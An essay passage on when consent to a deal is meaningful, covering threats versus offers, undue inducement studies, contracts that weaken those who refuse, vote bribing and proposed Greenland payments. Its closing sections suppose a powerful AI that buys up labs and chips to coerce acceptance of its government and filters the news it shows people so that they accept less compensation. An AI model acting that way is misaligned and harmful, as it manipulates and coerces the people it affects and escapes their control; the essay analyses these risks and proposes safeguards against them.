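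Kidney exchange is one of these. Suppose two patients each have a relative who is willing to donate but is not a match, so each relative gives a kidney to the other patient, without payment. Sandel observes that whether people find this acceptable depends on how they think about the body. It suits those who believe organs should be gifts. Those who believe that removing an organ violates the body would reject it, and those who believe people own their bodies would see no reason to forbid cash. Ann could make Cem a similar offer, to close an old farm that cages more hens than the new one would.

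Restitution gives people what they are already owed, so a thief who returns a wedding ring is not buying anything from its owner. But an offer made before the harm can become a fee for permission to cause it. Sandel imagines a rich hiker who throws a beer can into the Grand Canyon and treats the $100 fine as the price of convenience. A very rich AI could treat any fixed penalty the same way.

A benefit for the whole community, such as a park, avoids paying individuals to drop their objections, but it may still be unrelated to why they objected. In Washington State, casino promoters once proposed a law that would legalise their business and share 10 percent of the profits among everyone who voted in the referendum. Sharing the money widely did not address the objection that gambling is wrong.

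Ann could instead spend the 7 on the hens. If she replaced the cages with open barns and Cem then dropped his objection, his consent would be good evidence that they now agreed about the farm, because he would have gained nothing for himself. If he thinks people should not keep hens at all, he will object to the barns too.

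## Offers that coerce, and deals that weaken those who refuse

Cem could have turned down Ann's offer of 7 for the hen farm and been no worse off, so his acceptance was good evidence that he preferred the deal. Acceptance is much weaker evidence when refusing is dangerous, especially if the proposer created the danger.

### Threats and offers

A robber and a drug company can both tell someone to choose between her money and her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes how the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished such cases in 1969. On his account, one person coerces another by credibly saying he will make some action less attractive to her, so that she avoids it at least partly for that reason. To tell threats from offers, Nozick compared each proposal with the normal or expected course of events. The robber's victim would normally keep both her money and her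 life, so his proposal makes her worse off and is a threat. A patient does not normally get the drug for free, so the company's proposal gives her an option she lacked and is an offer.

But "expected" can mean what will probably happen or what ought to happen. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day offers to skip the beating if the slave does an unpleasant task. If the beating harms the slave by 10 units and the task by 4, doing the task leaves him 6 better off than on a usual day but 4 worse off than on a day when nobody beats him. Nozick uses whichever starting point the recipient prefers, which here is the day without a beating, so the proposal is a threat.

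If gains were measured against a usual day, a unanimity rule would count the task as an improvement for both owner and slave. The group therefore has to rule out such treatment first, as it did with payments to slave owners.

Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, objects to defining coercion as a violation of someone's rights, because calling a deal coercive would then add nothing to an argument about rights. He asks instead whether the proposer actively prevents the other person from reaching an alternative they would strongly prefer. In his example, a factory owner kidnaps a worker, leaves him on an island and offers him a terrible job there. The owner of the island's only other factory, who had no part in the kidnapping, makes the same offer. The worker is better off accepting either job than starving, but Zimmerman thinks that only the kidnapper coerces him, while the other owner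 exploits him by using his desperation to get very favourable terms.

### A child's surgery

The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave a harder case. A child will die without an operation that her mother cannot afford. A millionaire who had nothing to do with the illness offers to pay for it if the mother has sex with him. Feinberg called this a coercive offer, because it can put as much pressure on her as a threat would.

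The millionaire exploits the mother but does not coerce her under Zimmerman's test, because he did not put the operation out of her reach. Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) reaches the same conclusion by a different test, under which a proposal is coercive only if refusing would leave a person worse off than she ought to be and she has no reasonable choice but to give in. The mother has no reasonable choice, but a man does not usually violate a stranger's rights by declining to pay for her surgery. If he did have a duty to pay, the proposal would be coercive under Wertheimer's test but still not under Zimmerman's.

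The distinction suggests different remedies. The kidnapped worker needs someone to stop the kidnapper and take him home. Banning the millionaire's offer would leave the child to die, whereas free hospital treatment would let the mother refuse it. The mother's consent shows that she prefers the deal to her child's death, but it does not show that the terms are fair.

### Can a payment be too large?

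Undue inducement usually means an offer so attractive that it clouds a person's judgement. Medical ethicists, for example, worry that large payments could make volunteers overlook the risks of a study. The mother's case is different because she understands exactly what she is agreeing to.

Halpern, Volpp and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation*, randomly varied how much people were offered to join two real trials. In a trial about giving up smoking, they offered nothing, $200 or $500, and the share who agreed rose from 22 percent without payment to 47 percent with $500. In a trial about getting patients to walk, 45 percent agreed without payment, 48 percent with $100 and 43 percent with $300, so money made no clear difference.

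Halpern and colleagues found no sign that money blinded people to danger. If it had, larger payments should have had an especially strong effect on those who thought the trial was risky. On their measure, 1 means that payment sways people equally however much risk they see, and higher values mean that it has more effect on those who see more risk. They had decided in advance to tolerate anything below 2, and the results ruled out values above 1.15. A similar test of whether payment sways poorer people more than richer ones ruled out values above 1.26. Larger payments also had no significant effect on the time people spent reading about the risks or how well they understood the trial. Halpern told The Hospitalist that the results should settle concerns about "moderate incentives in low-risk trials", which leaves dangerous trials and very large sums untested.

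Ambuehl (2024), in *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, offered American students either $3 or $30 to eat whole insects, and let many of them first choose between a video that argued for eating them and one that argued against it. The larger payment raised the share who chose the encouraging video from 81 to 89 percent. Someone who might miss out on $30 has good reason to look for arguments in favour, so this choice need not be self-deception.

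After deciding, the students had to look at the insects, touch them and name the lowest price they would now accept. About a fifth of the choices at $3 turned out to be mistakes, compared with just under a tenth at $30. When Ambuehl allowed for the possibility that the payment itself had changed the prices students later named, the higher payment increased losses as well as gains. Even then, no way of weighing the losses against the gains justified allowing the $3 offer but banning the $30 one.

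Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, accept that money does not distort how people see risks, but worry about people who don't want to take part and need the money too badly to refuse. They would therefore limit incentives to about €100, on top of compensation for people's time and trouble. This limit would not rule out Ann's payment to Cem for project X, since 6 of the 7 only makes up for his loss. But if people accept because they are poor, relieving their poverty protects them better than reducing the payment, which leaves them just as much in need.

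### Four farmers and a company

People can agree one by one to a deal that harms them all, even if they are well informed and under no pressure at the start. *Contracts and Externalities* (Genicot and Ray, 2003) studies a buyer who offers contracts to several people, where those who refuse do worse as more of the others sign.

Suppose four farmers run a market together, and a company wants each of them to sign an exclusive contract. A farmer who stays independent earns 10 if all four do, 7 if three do, 4 if two do, and 1 if no one else does. Each contract is worth 5 to the company before it pays the farmer. The company approaches each farmer once, in turn, and everyone can work out what will happen next.

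| Farmer | What happens if this farmer refuses | Lowest offer the farmer accepts | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The company gives up, and all four stay independent | 10 | −5 |
| Second | The company gives up, and three stay independent | 7 | −2 |
| Third | The company still signs the fourth | 1 | 4 |
| Fourth | This farmer is the only one left | 1 | 4 |

If the third farmer refused, the fourth and last could earn 4 beside him, so the company could pay the fourth 4 and still make a profit of 1. The third would then be left alone with 1, so he accepts 1 now. If the second farmer refused, however, the company would have to pay the third 7 and could then make only 1 on the fourth. It would give up, so the second farmer can demand 7. By similar reasoning, the first can demand 10.

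The company pays 19 for contracts worth 20. The farmers earned 40 together and now have 19, although nobody deceived them and each did as well by signing as by refusing. Genicot and Ray find the same general pattern, in which the buyer first makes good offers to some people and then much worse ones to the rest. If the buyer can return to people who refused, they can sometimes hold out for a while, but they eventually give in and always end up with less than if everyone had stayed free.

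Such deals can also remove the alternatives that would have made refusal possible. Genicot (2001), in *Bonded Labor and Serfdom*, argues that poor workers may choose bondage because its availability keeps better options from developing, so a ban could help them.

A unanimity rule stops the company only if the other farmers must also consent to the first contract. They would veto it, because it cuts their incomes from 10 to 7. If each contract needs only the consent of the company and the farmer who signs it, all four contracts satisfy the rule.

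### Buying a majority for three cents

Under majority rule, a buyer can do even better. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) gives the example of three neighbours who jointly own a green area that a developer wants to buy cheaply and cover with houses. Two votes are enough to approve the sale, which would cost each neighbour $100. The developer promises each of them one cent for voting yes, plus another $100 if that vote is decisive.

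| How the other two vote | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | $0 | 1 cent |
| One yes, one no | $0 | 1 cent, after a loss of $100 and a payment of $100.01 |
| Both yes | −$100 | −$99.99 |

Voting yes is one cent better in every row, so all three vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, because the sale would have passed with two. The developer pays three cents in total, and the neighbours lose $300.

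The scheme works only if the sale gets more yes votes than it needs. Under a unanimity rule, the sale needs all three votes, so if all three vote yes, each vote is decisive. The developer then owes each neighbour $100.01, or $300.03 altogether, and goes ahead only if the land is worth at least that much to her. The same holds for a group of any size, because each member can veto the sale however the others vote.

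Other protections raise the price less. If the ballot is secret, the developer cannot tell whose vote was decisive. She can still promise payments that depend on the overall result, but Dal Bó calculates that she would have to pay two of the neighbours $100 each, which leaves the third uncompensated. He also considers letting the group vote secretly, after hearing the offers, to switch to unanimity. The developer can then no longer capture the vote for almost nothing, and if any one member can demand the switch, she cannot push through a sale that does more harm than good.

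A veto does not protect the neighbours if the developer can make their green area unpleasant while they decide. In *Contracting with Externalities*, Segal (1999) studies buyers whose contracts affect people who do not sign, and finds that a buyer who can tie each person's deal to what the others say can reach the outcome with the largest total gain while threatening anyone who holds out with the harshest possible punishment. An efficient result therefore does not show that people were free to refuse it.

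### Paying someone not to do harm

In their Forethought essay on compromise, MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that threats could cancel many of the benefits of moral trade. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can commit to mistreating a large number of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob would think the world better if Alice had never existed, whereas in an ordinary trade neither side thinks the other's ability to bargain has made the world worse.

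Suppose Alice threatens to mistreat Bob unless he pays her 50. Carrying out the threat would cost her 1 and him 100, so both are better off if he pays. A unanimity rule that defines the status quo as whatever happens without agreement would therefore approve the payment. To prevent this, the rule has to exclude from the status quo any harm that someone would do only because the other person refused to pay.

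That requires judging intentions. Zimmerman compares two prosecutors who each charge a suspect with a serious crime and later offer to accept a guilty plea to a lesser one. The first brought the charge because he could prove it. The second has a weak case and brought the charge to frighten the suspect into a plea. Zimmerman thinks only the second prosecutor coerces the suspect. But the two case files may look the same, just as nobody can be sure whether a neighbour wants the extra storey he offers not to build.

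If Alice knew that Bob would refuse all such demands, she would gain nothing from threatening him. But she might commit to a threat before she knew this, or doubt that he would refuse, and then carry it out. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that this need not happen often to do great damage. If resources spent on harm do 100 times as much bad as the same resources spent well do good, using 1 percent of resources for harm outweighs the good done by the other 99 percent. They are not sure that people with very different values would all agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats. Under a unanimity rule, people who expect to profit from threats could veto it.

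### Payments to Greenlanders

In January 2026, Reuters reported that American officials had discussed paying Greenlanders to secede from Denmark and perhaps join the United States. Two sources mentioned sums from $10,000 to $100,000 a person, according to RTÉ's *Trump administration mulls payments to sway Greenlanders to join US*, which carried the report. Paying all 57,000 residents the highest sum would cost $5.7 billion. The report described internal discussions, not an offer, and it was unclear what Greenlanders would have to do for the money.

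Without a threat, such a proposal would give Greenlanders another option. They could turn it down and remain part of the Danish kingdom, and surveys cited by RTÉ show that most of them do not want to join the United States. But the White House said that military action was possible, although it preferred to buy the island or use diplomacy. American forces had just captured Venezuela's president, which made military action more credible.

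Suppose a Greenlander would need $300,000 to accept American rule, and her vote will decide the matter. If voting no would keep the United States out, she turns down an offer of $100,000. If she expects the United States to take the island anyway and pay her nothing, accepting reduces her loss from $300,000 to $200,000. She is better off accepting if she thinks the chance of annexation after a refusal is above two thirds. She would then be voting yes because she took the threat seriously, even though the money didn't make up for her loss.

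The combined proposal is a threat by Nozick's test, because Greenlanders both expect and are entitled to live without an invasion. It would still be a threat if the payment were ten times larger, although more people might then have accepted even without the threat. The United States would first have to credibly rule out force to find out whether money alone could persuade them.

The voting rule would matter too. Officials could in theory have used payments to win a majority in a referendum on independence, or on an agreement that gives the American military free access in return for services. The measure could then pass against the wishes of people whose losses exceeded any payment.

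### An AI that controls the alternatives

An AI that ran most of the economy would rarely have to threaten anyone, because it could influence what happened to people who said no. Zimmerman is inclined to call it coercion when a man quietly buys up all the penicillin and then charges a sick customer an outrageous price. If an accident had destroyed everyone else's supply, Zimmerman would call the same price exploitation.

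The same distinction applies to an AI that invents a cure for ageing and offers it only to people who accept its government. The AI exploits its lead if others remain free to develop their own cure, and it also coerces them if it has bought up the laboratories and computer chips they would need. By Wertheimer's test, whether the offer is coercive depends on whether people have a right to the cure, and so partly on who owns what the AI produces.

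The philosopher Joan McGregor focuses on power instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a stronger party coerces a weaker one when the weaker party depends on it, it can influence whether something terrible happens to the weaker party, and it takes advantage of this. An AI that supplied everyone's food and medicine would meet the first two conditions. Whether it coerced people would depend only on whether it took advantage of its position, so this test suits such an AI better than a test based on who caused the dependence.

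The AI could also unintentionally weaken people who refuse its offers. Suppose it offers comfortable homes in a new city to everyone in Cem's town. As his neighbours leave, the school, the shops and the surgery close. Cem may then accept much less than the AI offered the first family to leave. The other families chose freely, but Cem never agreed to lose his neighbours and local services.

An AI could reduce the compensation needed for consent even further by changing what people want. Suppose Cem needs 6 to accept project X, but after a year of reading news that an AI selects for him, he would accept 2. If the news was true and balanced, he may have learned that he had overestimated his loss. If the AI left out everything that counted against the project, it is partly responsible for the lower figure. Asking him afterwards whether he minds is a poor check, because the AI may have shaped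 that answer as well. It would be safer to ask him beforehand which kinds of influence he accepts, and to have someone other than the AI record what it showed him.

### Making it safe to refuse

The most direct safeguard is to guarantee people a decent position whatever they answer. If the child gets her operation anyway, the millionaire can't use it as a bargaining tool. Suppose each farmer who refuses is sure of 10, however many others sign. The company would then have to pay 40 for contracts worth 20 in total, so it would leave the market alone. If the contracts were worth 12 each, it could pay the four farmers 10 each and still make 8. The guarantee therefore blocks the harmful deal without blocking a beneficial one.

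The guarantee works only if it covers what people lose when others accept. A fixed income would not protect Cem if the last doctor had left his town. People will also not feel free to refuse if they fear losing the guarantee later, so it has to come from someone other than the AI, or at least from an arrangement the AI cannot cancel.

Independent advice helps people who might misunderstand an offer. In a second experiment, Ambuehl paid people to risk losing €100 and let them choose between an adviser who tended to recommend the risk and one who tended to warn against it. Higher payments led more people to choose the adviser who tended to recommend it. An AI seeking consent could be required to provide both kinds of adviser, as long as it did not train or pay them. But no adviser can help the mother, because she already understands that she has only one way to save her child.

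A withdrawal period would help people like the students who changed their minds once they had touched the insects. It has to end before anything irreversible happens, such as the flooding of a valley, and before the results of a bet or an insurance contract are known. All four farmers also need to be able to withdraw before any of their contracts takes effect, because if the first changes his mind after the other three have signed, he goes back to a market where he earns 1.

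A single vote on the whole package, with a veto for everyone, solves that problem by making the contracts depend on each other. The farmers would compare 19 with 40 and refuse. A single vote also leaves no spare votes for a scheme like the developer's, and it prevents the chains of vote trades that can leave everyone worse off.

The vote protects people only if the status quo stays where it was. An AI that lost the vote could let conditions get worse and propose the same package a year later, when more people would be desperate enough to accept it. To prevent this, the group could measure gains and losses in every later vote from people's position before the first one. It could also have someone the AI cannot overrule restore that position if people refuse again.
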